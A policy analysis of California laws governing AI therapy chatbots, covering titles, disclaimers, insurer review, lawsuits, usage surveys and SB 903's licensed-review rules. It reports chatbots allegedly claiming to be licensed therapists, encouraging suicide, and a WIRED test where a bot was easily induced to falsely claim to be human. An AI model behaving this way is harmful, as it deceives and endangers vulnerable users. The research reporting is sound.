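Suppose a chatbot begins every conversation with this sentence, disclosing that it is software but claiming to do a therapist's job. Whether the company has broken AB 489 depends on what "therapist" implies and how much the rest of the sentence offsets that implication.

There is a good argument that "therapist" alone is not a protected title. Section 2902 lists "psychotherapist" but not "therapist". Section 4980 doesn't list it either, although the word is part of the licence's name. Physical and occupational therapists, who don't treat depression with talk therapy, also use the word. AB 489 makes bans on "specified" terms enforceable, and it is hard to argue that a statute specifies a word it leaves out. Because misusing a title can be a crime, a court would have another reason to resolve any real doubt in the company's favour.

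The opposing argument starts with section 4980's ban on "any similar titles" and any other word implying that someone performs the services those titles suggest. A board could argue that the ban was meant to cover words like "therapist". The Department of Consumer Affairs uses "therapists" to mean people its boards license. The Assembly privacy committee's analysis of AB 489 begins with the statement that nobody can claim to be a "doctor, nurse, therapist, or other medical professional" without proper training and certification. And when a chatbot offers to talk about someone's depression, people won't take "therapist" to mean a physical therapist.

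The words "not a human" matter most for the rule against implying that a licensed human is providing care. On a literal reading, a chatbot that denies being human cannot also imply that a natural person is providing the care. The company would lose that defence if it suggested elsewhere that human clinicians were involved, for example by falsely advertising that "our therapists check every session".

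Admitting that the chatbot is an AI is a weaker defence under the rule on titles, which doesn't mention natural persons. If the chatbot said "I am an AI psychologist, not a human", it would be using a listed word, and section 2902 has no exception for titles with "AI" in front of them. The company's best reply would be that AB 489 concerns titles that imply the user of the title has a licence, and that people know software can't have one.

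Such statements may not protect users very well. The Senate analysts quoted Celeste Kidd, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, who said that telling people they are talking to AI may not prevent harm, because chatbots give an illusion of deep insight that is "very hard to break once cast". Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the Assembly privacy committee that it was deceptive for AI to present itself as "an AI Doctor or Robot MD". The Board of Psychology's advisory also supports this concern, since a consumer could believe that an "AI therapist" was acting as a licensed provider even while knowing it was software.

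These are better arguments for a stricter law than for a broad reading of this one. Character.AI's "Therapist" claimed a licence outright, and a small notice that everything was fiction did little to correct it. The sentence in the example claims no licence and puts the correction in the same breath. If legislators had wanted to forbid it, they could have left the words "natural person" out of AB 489. The narrower reading is therefore the more likely one, though not by so much that a careful company could ignore the other. The table applies it to four statements, each from a chatbot with no clinician behind it:

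| What the chatbot tells the user | Rule on protected titles | Rule on implying a licensed human |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a licensed psychologist" | Breach | Breach |
| "I am an AI psychologist, not a human" | Probably a breach | Probably no breach |
| "I am an AI therapist, not a human" | Probably no breach | Probably no breach |
| "I am an AI, and you seem to have depression" | No breach | No breach |

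Staff of the Senate privacy committee analysed SB 903 in April 2026. They wrote that, despite AB 489, there were still concerns that many mental health chatbots were operating "in a legal gray area".

### AB 3030 and messages to patients

AB 489 restricts what AI can be presented as, and neither of its rules requires a clinician to check AI output. Two laws from 2024 came closer to requiring such a check, but they apply to health care organisations and insurers.

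AB 3030, by Assemblymember Lisa Calderon, covers health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. If one of them uses generative AI to produce a message about a patient's clinical information, the message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. A message that only confirms an appointment does not count as clinical.

A letter or email must display the disclaimer prominently at the beginning. An online chat or video must display it throughout. In an audio message or telephone call, the patient must hear it at the start and at the end.

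A *WIRED* test described by the Assembly privacy committee shows why a legislator might want the telephone rule. The test used a customer service bot from Bland AI in a mock call from a dermatology office. The bot had instructions to disclose that it was AI, but the testers easily got it to claim that it was human, and it promised that the patient would not know the difference. If a real dermatology office used such a bot to discuss test results, AB 3030 would require the disclaimer. AB 489 would apply only if the bot also implied that it was a nurse or another licensed professional.

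AB 3030 does not require the disclaimer or instructions if a licensed or certified human provider has read and reviewed the message. A clinic can therefore send patients AI-written messages without disclosing that AI wrote them, as long as a provider reviews each one first.

AB 3030 is therefore a fairly weak forerunner of SB 903's licensed-review requirement, because it lets clinics choose disclosure instead of review. A clinic that includes the disclaimer can send a patient an AI-generated explanation of a diagnosis without a clinician reading the message first. The exemption for reviewed messages, as the Senate committees summarised it, requires only that a provider has "read and reviewed" the message. SB 903 would have required review and approval, and approving a treatment plan involves making a decision about it as well as reading it.

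The exemption is also more practical for letters and emails than for live chats. A doctor can review a draft email about blood results before it goes out, but reviewing every reply in a live chat would make the chat pointless. A clinic with a chatbot will therefore normally have to display the disclaimer.

AB 3030 does not cover consumer therapy chatbots because it applies to health facilities, clinics and medical practices, and the company behind an app such as Replika is none of these. If a clinic gave the same chatbot to its patients, the clinic would have to comply when the chatbot discussed their clinical information. The law may also not cover a psychologist in solo practice, since it lists physicians' offices but not psychologists' offices.

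### SB 1120 and insurers' decisions

Health insurers often pay for treatment only if they consider it medically necessary, and they have increasingly used software to help decide. By August 2025, Cigna, Humana and UnitedHealth faced lawsuits accusing them of relying on algorithms to deny claims or cut off payments early, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. In 2024, California had passed SB 1120, a law by Senator Josh Becker that requires clinicians to make decisions about medical necessity.

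SB 1120 applies to health plans and health insurers, including those that contract out their reviews of care. AI may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary. That person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Plans and insurers may still use AI in their reviews, but the software may not base its conclusions solely on data about groups of other patients.

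For example, an insurer's software might predict, from thousands of similar cases, that a patient who has had weekly psychotherapy for a year will benefit little from more sessions. The insurer can't stop paying based on that prediction alone. A licensed professional who understands the patient's condition has to review the case and decide.

SB 1120 requires stronger human review than AB 3030 because an insurer cannot avoid the review by adding a disclaimer. It is also closer to SB 903, which would have made a licensed professional responsible for certain clinical judgments. But SB 1120 covers insurers' coverage decisions, not how a therapist or chatbot delivers care.

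SB 1120 does not cover a consumer therapy chatbot because its maker is not an insurer and the chatbot is not used to approve treatment. But its advice can have an effect similar to a denial of coverage. If the chatbot in Fresno told the woman that her depression was too mild to need a therapist, she might never look for one. An insurer that refused to pay for the same therapy on the same grounds would need a licensed clinician to make the decision.

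## The evidence on whether the earlier laws left a gap

The sponsors argued that California needed another law because people use chatbots for therapy, chatbots harm some of them, and the 2025 laws still allow chatbots to provide it. Those laws make companies disclose that a chatbot is AI, respond to talk of suicide and avoid false credentials. There is good evidence that millions of people ask chatbots for mental health advice. The evidence of harm is mostly about suicide, which SB 243 already covers. Much less is known about whether everyday therapy from chatbots harms people.

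### How many people use chatbots for therapy

The most detailed figures for young people come from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), a November 2025 survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, about 58% of those invited. Of the respondents, 19.2% had at some point sought a chatbot's advice about their mental health when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, equivalent to about 8 million people nationally. Of those who had, 43% did so at least monthly, 92% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, and 63% had told nobody about it.

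The "one in eight" figure that circulated during the debate over SB 903 appears to come from the same team's earlier survey, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*. The researchers worded the question slightly differently in that survey, so some of the apparent rise may not be real.

The health policy organisation KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. In the past year, 16% had used AI for information or advice about their mental health, including 28% of those under 30. Nearly twice as many adults (29%) had asked AI about their physical health. These figures are hard to reconcile with CalMatters' report that companionship and "therapy" had been the top use of chatbots for two years.

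Neither survey measured therapy specifically. A teenager who once asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam would count in the first one. KFF did ask adults what they had used AI for, and the answers closest to therapy were getting advice or coping skills (11% of all adults) and talking through personal concerns as if with a companion (9%). So perhaps one adult in ten has done something like what the woman in Fresno did, and presumably fewer have kept it up for weeks.

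Padilla's claim that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few providers matches the finding of a 2022 survey commissioned by the state. LAist, which reported the finding, described a woman in rural Amador County who took about two and a half years to find help. She said providers had turned her away because her problem wasn't severe enough. According to KFF Health News, the state was short about a third of the 8,100 psychiatrists and 117,000 licensed therapists it needed.

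The shortage explains some chatbot use, but probably not most of it. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. But among everyone who had used AI for any health question, 65% said wanting a quick answer was a major reason, while only 19% said the same of being unable to afford a provider and 18% of having no regular provider or appointment. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely than others to have asked a chatbot, so many use chatbots alongside professional care.

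### What the lawsuits allege

The Assembly privacy committee's staff described three lawsuits in their July 2026 analysis of SB 903. None has produced a verdict, so the plaintiffs' accounts of what the chatbots did remain allegations.

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. She alleged that its chatbots had pushed him to kill himself and had sexualised conversations with him, and that one had claimed to be a licensed therapist.

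The parents of J.F., a Texas boy with autism, alleged that Character.AI's chatbots made him violent towards them and that he lost 20 pounds. One character was a fictional psychologist, shown as a sympathetic middle-aged woman in an airy office. When J.F. asked about his conflict with his parents, the character allegedly told him his childhood had been "robbed from" him and asked whether he felt it was too late to get that time back.

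In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and several others. The court filings contained no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, as reported in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. AP listed Texas among the states with settled cases but did not name J.F., whose family's suit was probably among those settled.

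The third suit, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, is still pending. It alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and gave him extensive advice on methods. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

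A San Francisco judge now oversees the Raine suit and similar ones. There were 13 when the court first grouped them in January 2026 and 33 by December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a service, as OpenAI argues, the families could not use product liability law, which is stricter on companies than negligence law.

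The events in all three suits took place before SB 243 and AB 489 were in force. If a chatbot did the same things to a child in California now, the two laws would cover some of them:

| Alleged conduct | Lawsuit | Coverage under the 2025 laws |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be a licensed therapist | Setzer | AB 489 prohibits it |
| Presenting a character as a psychologist | J.F. | AB 489 probably prohibits it |
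| Encouraging suicide or advising on methods | Setzer, Raine | SB 243 requires a protocol to prevent it |
| Sexualised conversation in writing | Setzer | SB 243 covers it only in part, and only if the operator knows the user is a minor |
| Telling a boy that his childhood had been stolen | J.F. | Neither law covers it |
| Discouraging a boy from turning to his family | Raine | Neither law covers it, unless it counts as suicide content |

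SB 243's requirement to refer users to crisis services might not have changed much for Raine, since OpenAI says ChatGPT had already referred him repeatedly. The law's duty to prevent suicide content would have mattered more.

J.F.'s case gives the sponsors the strongest support of the three. The alleged harm did not involve suicide, so SB 243's protocol would not have applied, and under AB 489 the company could have kept the character's replies and changed only its job title. But J.F., Setzer and Raine were all children, and SB 1119 will restrict chatbot therapy for children from July 2027. That weakens the lawsuits as support for SB 903, because the remaining gap in consumer chatbots mainly affects adults.

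### How chatbots answer people in crisis

Lawsuits can't show how often chatbots behave badly, but researchers have tested this with simulated users. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), from a Singapore government agency and the research group FAR.AI, is the largest recent comparison of companion apps with general assistants. The researchers had an AI model play six invented people, from teenagers to an elderly person, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. The model held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with Replika, three Character.AI characters (one called "Therapist") and four general assistants. A second AI model then flagged harmful behaviour in the replies, such as agreeing with a user's hopeless beliefs or giving instructions.

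The companion apps averaged 15.1 flags per conversation. Among the general assistants, Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, while GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 1.4. Even the last two had at least one flag in almost half of their conversations, though Liao and colleagues attributed these flags to isolated misjudgements.

The difference is hard to dismiss because of its size, but the scores depend on an AI model's judgement. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, and two disagreed with the one for "substituting professional care", the harm closest to SB 903's subject. The researchers revised their definitions in response. SB 243 was in force when the tests took place in mid-2026, but it protects only users in California, and the invented users were Singaporean. The results therefore don't show whether companies were complying with it.

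A chatbot's safety also depends on how people access it. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five AI models each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times through the companies' own apps and 100 times through the programming interfaces that other businesses use to build products on those models. For the questions that clinicians rated riskiest, the models gave direct answers 4.6% of the time in the apps and 24.8% of the time through the interfaces.

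A start-up that builds a therapy app on one of these models gets the less guarded version unless it adds its own protections. The researchers added no safety instructions, so the rates for real products probably fall between the two.

Smaller apps have done badly in earlier tests. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a June 2026 review of 11 studies, cites one in which 48% of the commercial chatbot apps tested never directed suicidal users to emergency services. Chatbots designed by clinicians did better. Another review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found that chatbots had become much better at responding when a simulated teenager said outright that they wanted to die. But in one test it describes, a chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time to a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm.

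These studies are good evidence that chatbots can be dangerous to suicidal people. They are weaker evidence for SB 903, because SB 243 already requires a suicide protocol and SB 903 would not have set a standard for how well the protocol must work.

Legislators had less evidence about harm outside a crisis, such as a wrong diagnosis or months of unsuitable exercises. The Senate privacy committee's staff cited a Stanford study that concluded therapy chatbots could contribute to "harmful stigma and dangerous responses". The Assembly staff cited a survey in which half of psychiatrists and over 70% of counsellors worried that AI would make mental health worse overall. In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026, 36% thought chatbots did more to hurt than help people who use them for depression, and 17% thought the opposite (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for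 mental health support*, 2026). These opinions don't establish that chatbots do harm, and therapists have a professional interest in the question.

### Whether therapy chatbots help

Restricting chatbots would do little harm if they did nothing for people with depression. The early evidence came from Woebot, the scripted app that closed in 2025. Its 2017 trial compared about 35 students who used it for two weeks with a similar number who received only written information. Depression fell moderately more in the Woebot group, but anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. The Assembly staff had written that both depression and anxiety improved.

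A more relevant trial, by Heinz and colleagues (2025), tested Therabot, a chatbot that writes its own replies. Its name was also on Padilla's list of "AI Therapists". According to *The Digital Mirror*, a review of AI in mental health care, the trial had 210 participants and compared a month of treatment with a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average in the Therabot group, considerably more than in the waiting-list group.

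The result is impressive, but people on a waiting list know they are not being treated, which tends to make any treatment look better. Staff also monitored Therabot's conversations and could step in. The trial therefore suggests that a carefully built chatbot can help people when professionals are watching, but it offers little evidence about invented characters on entertainment sites.

Pooled results are more modest. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a November 2026 analysis, combined ten studies of depression with 1,301 participants. It found an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small to moderate, but results varied considerably between studies. The chatbots made no detectable difference to anxiety across eight studies with 1,161 participants.

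The chatbot in Fresno might therefore have helped the woman somewhat. It might also have kept her from getting better treatment, and trials lasting a few weeks are poorly suited to detecting that harm.

### The "Psychologist" character

CalMatters published its account of the "Psychologist" character on 6 August 2026, seven months after both 2025 laws took effect. Ibarra reported that the character described itself as an expert in "empathy" and "active listening" and carried a notice that it was AI and not a real person.

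SB 243 would have done little about this character. The notice probably satisfies the disclosure rule for adults, and the suicide protocol does not affect a conversation about ordinary anxiety or sadness. AB 489 is more useful because the character's name probably breaches its rule on protected titles.

The example is partly evidence of weak enforcement, because the character was online with a protected title in its name even though a law against that was already in force. SB 903 would have relied on the same licensing boards for enforcement, so the character might not have been removed any faster under it.

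If the company renamed the character "Good Listener" and changed nothing else, the title would no longer be a problem, and the character could answer every anxious message exactly as before. The sponsors had this gap in mind. SB 903's advertising ban might not have covered the renamed character either, if nothing about it purported to offer psychotherapy.

### Whether existing law was enough

The hospitals' and doctors' associations believed the earlier laws left no gap because the licensing laws already prohibited psychotherapy by AI. If they were right, the boards needed to enforce existing law, and a new law would mostly have added confusion.

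Even people who wanted the licensing laws to cover chatbots were unsure that they did. In a late 2024 letter, the American Psychological Association warned the Federal Trade Commission that chatbots posing as therapists might be escaping those laws. The letter said there was "a compelling legal argument" that the same prohibitions "ought to apply" to the chatbots, which is a weaker claim than saying that they do apply.

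A court may soon have to consider a similar question. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California over her death, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. They allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that kept her alive. If the court agrees, the hospitals' reading will look much stronger, and lawyers will try to extend it to psychotherapy. If it holds that software can't practise medicine, the sponsors will have been right about the gap. The court could also decide the case on other grounds.

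The California Medical Association's claim that SB 903 duplicated existing law was odd, because the association had sponsored AB 489, which was open to the same objection. A licensing board is more likely to act against a technology company under a statute that names AI than under one that governs what a "person" may do.

The opponents also argued that limits on AI would reduce access to care. TechNet was mostly worried about clinics' intake software, but the argument applies to consumer chatbots too. Someone who has waited two years for a therapist may have no other help, and taking away even a moderately useful chatbot would leave that person worse off.

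Surveys can't settle this, as KFF's poll shows. Only 42% of the adults who had used AI for mental health advice later followed up with a mental health professional. The other 58% may include both people who could never have seen a therapist and got some help from a chatbot, and people who would have found a therapist if the chatbot hadn't seemed good enough. To tell these groups apart, researchers would have to give some people on real waiting lists an unmonitored consumer chatbot and follow everyone long enough to see who recovered and who reached a therapist.

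## Licensed review of AI's clinical work

Without waiting for such a trial, SB 903's sponsors argued that a licensed professional should be responsible for the clinical decisions in therapy, however helpful a chatbot might be. The bill applied this principle in two proposed sections of the Business and Professions Code. Section 4989.83(a) limited AI to support work, and section 4989.84(b) listed five clinical acts that AI could do only with a licensed professional's review and approval. These rules are fairly easy to apply to paperwork in a clinic but much harder to apply to a live conversation or an app that someone uses at home.

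### Support work

Under the enrolled text on GovBuddy, anyone who "provides or facilitates" psychotherapy services could have used AI only for administrative or supplementary support, except as section 4989.84 allowed. Administrative support includes scheduling, billing and messages about logistics. Supplementary support includes keeping client records, analysing data to track a client's progress, and finding outside resources or referrals. In both cases the AI has to be helping a licensed professional with a task that doesn't involve psychotherapeutic communication.

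Psychotherapeutic communication means an interaction in a clinical or professional setting that is meant to diagnose or treat a mental health or substance use problem. A clinic's message telling a client with depression to write down the thought that kept her awake is psychotherapeutic communication, while a reminder of her three o'clock appointment is administrative. A leaflet on why people need regular sleep is neither, because the bill excluded general wellness education.

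Data analysis was the only supplementary task that SB 903 expressly required a licensed professional to review. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences had asked Padilla to consider requiring review of the others, including progress notes, but he did not add that requirement. Therapists often end progress notes with an assessment of the client and a plan for the next session. Software that drafts those parts is arguably generating an assessment or a treatment plan, which did need approval under the bill.

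### The five acts

| Act that needed review and approval | Example in a clinic |
|---|---|
| Making therapeutic decisions | Software moves a client from weekly to monthly sessions |
| Psychotherapeutic communication with clients | A chatbot takes a client through an exercise for panic attacks |
| Generating therapeutic recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses or treatment plans | Software drafts a 12-week plan for treating depression |
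| Detecting emotions or mental states | A program analyses a client's voice and reports that he is anxious |
| Performing triage or screening | An intake bot reads a new patient's answers and puts her on the urgent list |

The requirement applied to any "individual, corporation, or entity" using AI in connection with psychotherapy services, triage or screening, so a clinic would have had to comply even if only its receptionists used the software.

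Triage was the most contested of the five because clinics were already using AI for it. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a Kaiser Permanente therapist and union member quoted by the Office of Senator Padilla, said staff had seen AI "recommending the wrong type of treatment for our patients". She gave no figures, and her union was in a dispute with Kaiser over screening. But a therapist who read the recommendation could catch that kind of mistake.

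The list of people who could give approval includes supervised trainees and social work interns, so someone still in training could have approved an AI's treatment plan. A doctor, however, qualifies only if they devote a substantial portion of their time to psychiatry or the patient reasonably believes they do. Most family doctors don't devote that much time to psychiatry, although they treat a great deal of depression.

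### A depression score of 16

The PHQ-9 is a standard questionnaire for depression. It asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of nine problems, such as poor sleep or little interest in doing things. Each answer scores from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so the total runs from 0 to 27. Clinicians conventionally call a score of 15 to 19 "moderately severe". The ninth question asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself.

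Suppose the woman in Fresno gives up on her chatbot and contacts a clinic, where an AI intake bot asks her the nine questions. Seven of her answers score 2 and two score 1, for a total of 16.

Section 4989.84(e) listed three uses of AI that needed no prior review, and one of them fits this case. The bot could have asked the questions, added up the answers by the standard rules, and sent the answers and the total to a licensed professional. But it could not have used them to assess her condition, or to decide how urgently she needed therapy and of what kind or level. The table shows where that leaves some things a clinic might want the bot to do:

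| What the bot does with the 16 | Prior review and approval |
|---|---|
| Sends the nine answers and the total to a psychologist | Not needed |
| Adds the words "moderately severe depression" | Probably needed |
| Places her ahead of a patient who scored 9 | Needed |
| Tells her that she can safely wait six weeks | Needed |
| Books the next free appointment, as it does for everyone | Not needed |

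The severity label is debatable. A clinic could argue that the severity bands are part of the questionnaire's standard scoring rules. A licensing board could answer that "moderately severe" describes the patient's condition, which the bot is not allowed to assess. The bot can avoid this dispute by sending only the score, which any psychologist can interpret.

The rule on ranking can make a practical difference, even though a psychologist could sort the same patients by score in a few seconds. A psychologist who does so has chosen to sort them that way, and may notice that the patient who scored 9 has just lost her job and stopped eating. If the bot sorts them, her answers may go unread until her turn comes.

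The rule could also delay help. Suppose the woman finishes the questionnaire on a Friday night, and one of her two answers scoring 1 is to the ninth question, meaning she has had thoughts of death or self-harm on several days. The bot is allowed to send her answers to an inbox that no one will open until Monday, but it cannot decide that her case is urgent without a professional's approval.

Another of the three free uses helps a little, because AI could recommend that someone talk to a licensed professional about their need for therapy in response to an "articulated expression of serious mental health concerns". It is unclear whether choosing "several days" on a questionnaire counts. The provision also doesn't mention crisis lines, whose staff need not be licensed therapists. If the bot counts as a companion chatbot, SB 243 separately requires a crisis referral when a user expresses suicidal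 thoughts. To comply with both, the clinic would probably have done best to have a psychologist approve a fixed rule beforehand, such as showing a crisis number and paging the clinician on call after any answer above 0 to the ninth question.

The last exempt use was booking, cancelling and confirming appointments, sending reminders, and giving practical information before a visit, as long as none of this involved psychotherapeutic communication or triage.

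The questionnaire provision was hardly needed for an ordinary web form that adds up nine numbers, because the bill defined AI as a system that infers how to produce its output, and such a form infers nothing. The provision also required the bot to send the score to a licensed professional as SB 903 defined one. Family doctors routinely use the PHQ-9, but a bot that sent the score of 16 to a typical family doctor would not have met this condition. The clinic would then have had to argue that adding up the score was not screening in the first place, a result legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

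### Approving a plan and approving a conversation

The review requirement is best suited to work like AI-drafted treatment plans, because nothing happens to the client until a therapist has read the plan, corrected any errors and approved it. But SB 903 set no standard for the review, so a therapist with 40 plans to review in a morning could approve them all with barely a glance and still nominally have reviewed them. The bill did make licensed professionals responsible for using AI in a clinically appropriate way, which gives them a reason to read more carefully.

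A chatbot that a therapist assigns between sessions is harder. The client may be on her sofa at ten at night, but she is using the chatbot as part of her treatment, so this is very likely psychotherapeutic communication in a professional setting. Unless the tool qualified for the exception for FDA-cleared products, a licensed professional would have had to review and approve the communication. SB 903 did not define "review and approval", and there are at least four things it could mean in a conversation:

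- The therapist approves each reply before the client sees it. This is the most literal reading, and it defeats the purpose of a chatbot that is available at ten at night.
- The therapist tests the chatbot and approves it for this client. This is practical, but the therapist has then approved a product and not what it goes on to tell the client.
- A professional watches the conversation as it happens and can step in, somewhat as staff did in the Therabot trial. That is safer, but it takes up a lot of the professional time that the chatbot was supposed to save.
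- The therapist reads the transcript the next morning. By then the client has already had the advice.

The bill's wording suggests that reading transcripts afterwards would not meet the review requirement. Under section 4989.84(b), clinics could not "allow" AI to do the five acts without review and approval, which suggests that approval had to come first. Section 4989.84(e), which listed the exempt uses, called the requirement "prior review and approval".

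Advance approval could have worked well for scripted chatbots like Woebot, because a clinician can read every reply the software can give. Nobody can do that with generative AI, but a board might still have accepted advance approval if the therapist limited the topics and checked transcripts regularly. The bill let the licensing boards write regulations, and this question would have been an obvious subject for one. Until they addressed it, a cautious clinic would probably have stopped assigning generative chatbots.

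The staff of the Board of Behavioral Sciences were worried about losing apps that reinforce skills from therapy with guided exercises but make no therapeutic decisions of their own. The board asked Padilla to consider expressly allowing these apps under a professional's supervision. After the July amendments, its staff did not think he had dealt with the concern, unless the apps fell under the bill's exemption for public self-help materials that do not purport to offer psychotherapy. A publisher of cognitive behavioural exercises could argue that an app it offers to everyone is exempt, but that argument is weaker once a therapist has prescribed the app to treat a particular client's depression.

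Detecting emotions raises a similar problem, because software that recognises distress in a client's voice does so before anyone can approve the finding. The sensible reading is that a professional has to approve the result before the clinic acts on it, but the bill did not say that.

### Confiding in an assistant at home

The woman in Fresno was at home, with no professional involved, when her chatbot told her that she seemed to have depression. It is unclear whether SB 903 would have required a professional to be involved. This is the most important uncertainty in these sections, because far more people use chatbots on their own than through a clinic.

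The words "clinical or professional setting" appear only in the definition of psychotherapeutic communication, so they limit just one of the five acts and don't by themselves exclude her conversation from the bill. A chatbot can generate a diagnosis anywhere. It can also perform triage anywhere, for example by telling a user that her depression is too mild to need a therapist.

OpenAI would have had a better argument based on the scope of the review requirement, which applied only to AI used in connection with psychotherapy services, triage or screening. Psychotherapy services are those "provided to diagnose or treat" a mental health or substance use disorder. OpenAI could say that it provides ChatGPT to help people with almost anything, and that a user who brings up her low mood does not change the service's purpose. A board could reply that the software asked about her symptoms, diagnosed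 her and taught her a recognised treatment, so it provided psychotherapy services whatever the company intended.

There is evidence of legislative intent on both sides. The bill's stated purpose was to protect consumers from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". In July, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recommended rewriting a definition because it implied that "entirely delegating psychotherapy to AI" was unrestricted, so they evidently wanted the bill to cover software that works without a therapist.

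However, earlier versions of the bill explicitly barred anyone from providing psychotherapy in California unless a licensed professional conducted it. The June amendments removed that sentence and left a ban on advertising or purporting to offer psychotherapy through companion chatbots. If the review requirement covered every consumer chatbot, legislators would have removed one broad ban and kept another almost as broad. Section 4989.83(a) also defines support work as helping a licensed professional, which makes little sense for a service that has none.

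A general assistant was therefore probably outside the review requirement. A start-up that builds an app specifically to treat depression provides psychotherapy services on almost any reading, so the rules on diagnosis and treatment plans would have applied to it even though its users are at home. To comply, it would have had to hire licensed professionals to approve the app's clinical work. For a companion app that calls itself "supportive" but often drifts into therapy, lawyers could not have said with much confidence whether the requirement applied.

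### The exception for FDA-cleared tools

A tool could communicate with clients as a therapist would, without a professional's review, if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had "approved or cleared" it for that use and it complied with the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the federal health privacy law.

The FDA generally regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. A company that wants to sell an app as a treatment for depression normally has to supply evidence and get the agency's permission, while one that promises only to improve users' wellbeing usually does not. This gives makers of therapy-like apps a strong reason to avoid medical claims. Difficulties with the agency had already contributed to Woebot's closure.

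In 2024 the FDA cleared the mental health apps Rejoyn and DaylightRx. Rejoyn, a prescription app for adults who already take antidepressants, combines brain-training exercises with short lessons based on cognitive behavioural therapy. DaylightRx treats generalised anxiety disorder. Both take users through a set programme, and neither is a chatbot that writes its own replies. When an FDA advisory committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, the agency had not authorised any. Unless it authorised one in the next ten months, no generative therapy chatbot could have used the exception when Newsom vetoed the bill. Apps with set programmes had less need of the exception, because some of them may not count as AI.

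The exception also covered only communication. Suppose the FDA had cleared a chatbot for depression that chose each evening's exercise according to the client's mood. The chatbot could have talked to the client without review, but a professional would still have had to approve its recognition of her mood, which is detecting a mental state, and its choice of exercise, which is arguably a therapeutic decision. Unless a board read the exception generously, a California clinic could not have let the chatbot do alone what the FDA had cleared it to do.

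The words "approved or cleared" leave another gap. The FDA clears a device that is similar to one already on the market and approves certain high-risk devices. For a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, it can instead grant a "De Novo" request, and it does not call such a device approved or cleared. The first generative AI therapist might well come to market that way. The June version had exempted tools the FDA had "cleared, authorized, or approved", but legislators removed the word "authorized" when they deleted that exemption. The omission was probably accidental, and a court might have read "cleared" broadly enough to include De Novo devices.

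Compliance with HIPAA is also complicated, because the law applies mainly to health plans, health care providers and the clearing houses that process their data. A clinic has to follow it when using a chatbot, but a company selling an app directly to the public often doesn't. A board would probably have expected such a company to meet the same standards as a clinic, though the company could have claimed to comply because HIPAA didn't apply to it.

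### From the Illinois act to the August amendments

SB 903 was modeled on an act that Illinois passed in August 2025. In an article quoted by the Medical Board of California, Szoke, Pridgen and Held called it the first American state law to explicitly define and regulate the use of AI in psychotherapy. The act bars therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may produce recommendations and treatment plans if a licensed professional reviews and approves them. Szoke and colleagues thought the act left some questions unclear, such as whether session summaries or software that flags risks counted as therapeutic communication.

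The version Padilla introduced in January 2026 had the same four rules. According to the law firm Reed Smith, it also had an exception for communication through an FDA-approved, HIPAA-compliant product. The Illinois act has no such exception, which is one reason ATA Action, the telehealth group, opposed it.

By the fourth and last set of amendments, in August, the rules were considerably looser:

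| Version (2026) | AI could do with a professional's approval | AI could not do at all | FDA exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Recommendations and treatment plans | Independent decisions, communication, detecting emotions | Approved products, for communication |
| April | Recommendations, assessments, diagnoses and treatment plans | Independent decisions, communication, detecting emotions, triage | Products consistent with certain FDA guidance, for communication |
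| June | Recommendations, assessments, diagnoses and treatment plans | Independent decisions, communication, detecting emotions, triage | Approved products, for communication, plus a general exemption |
| July | All five acts | Nothing on the list | Approved or cleared products, for communication |
| August | All five acts, with three uses needing no prior approval | Nothing on the list | Approved or cleared products, for communication |

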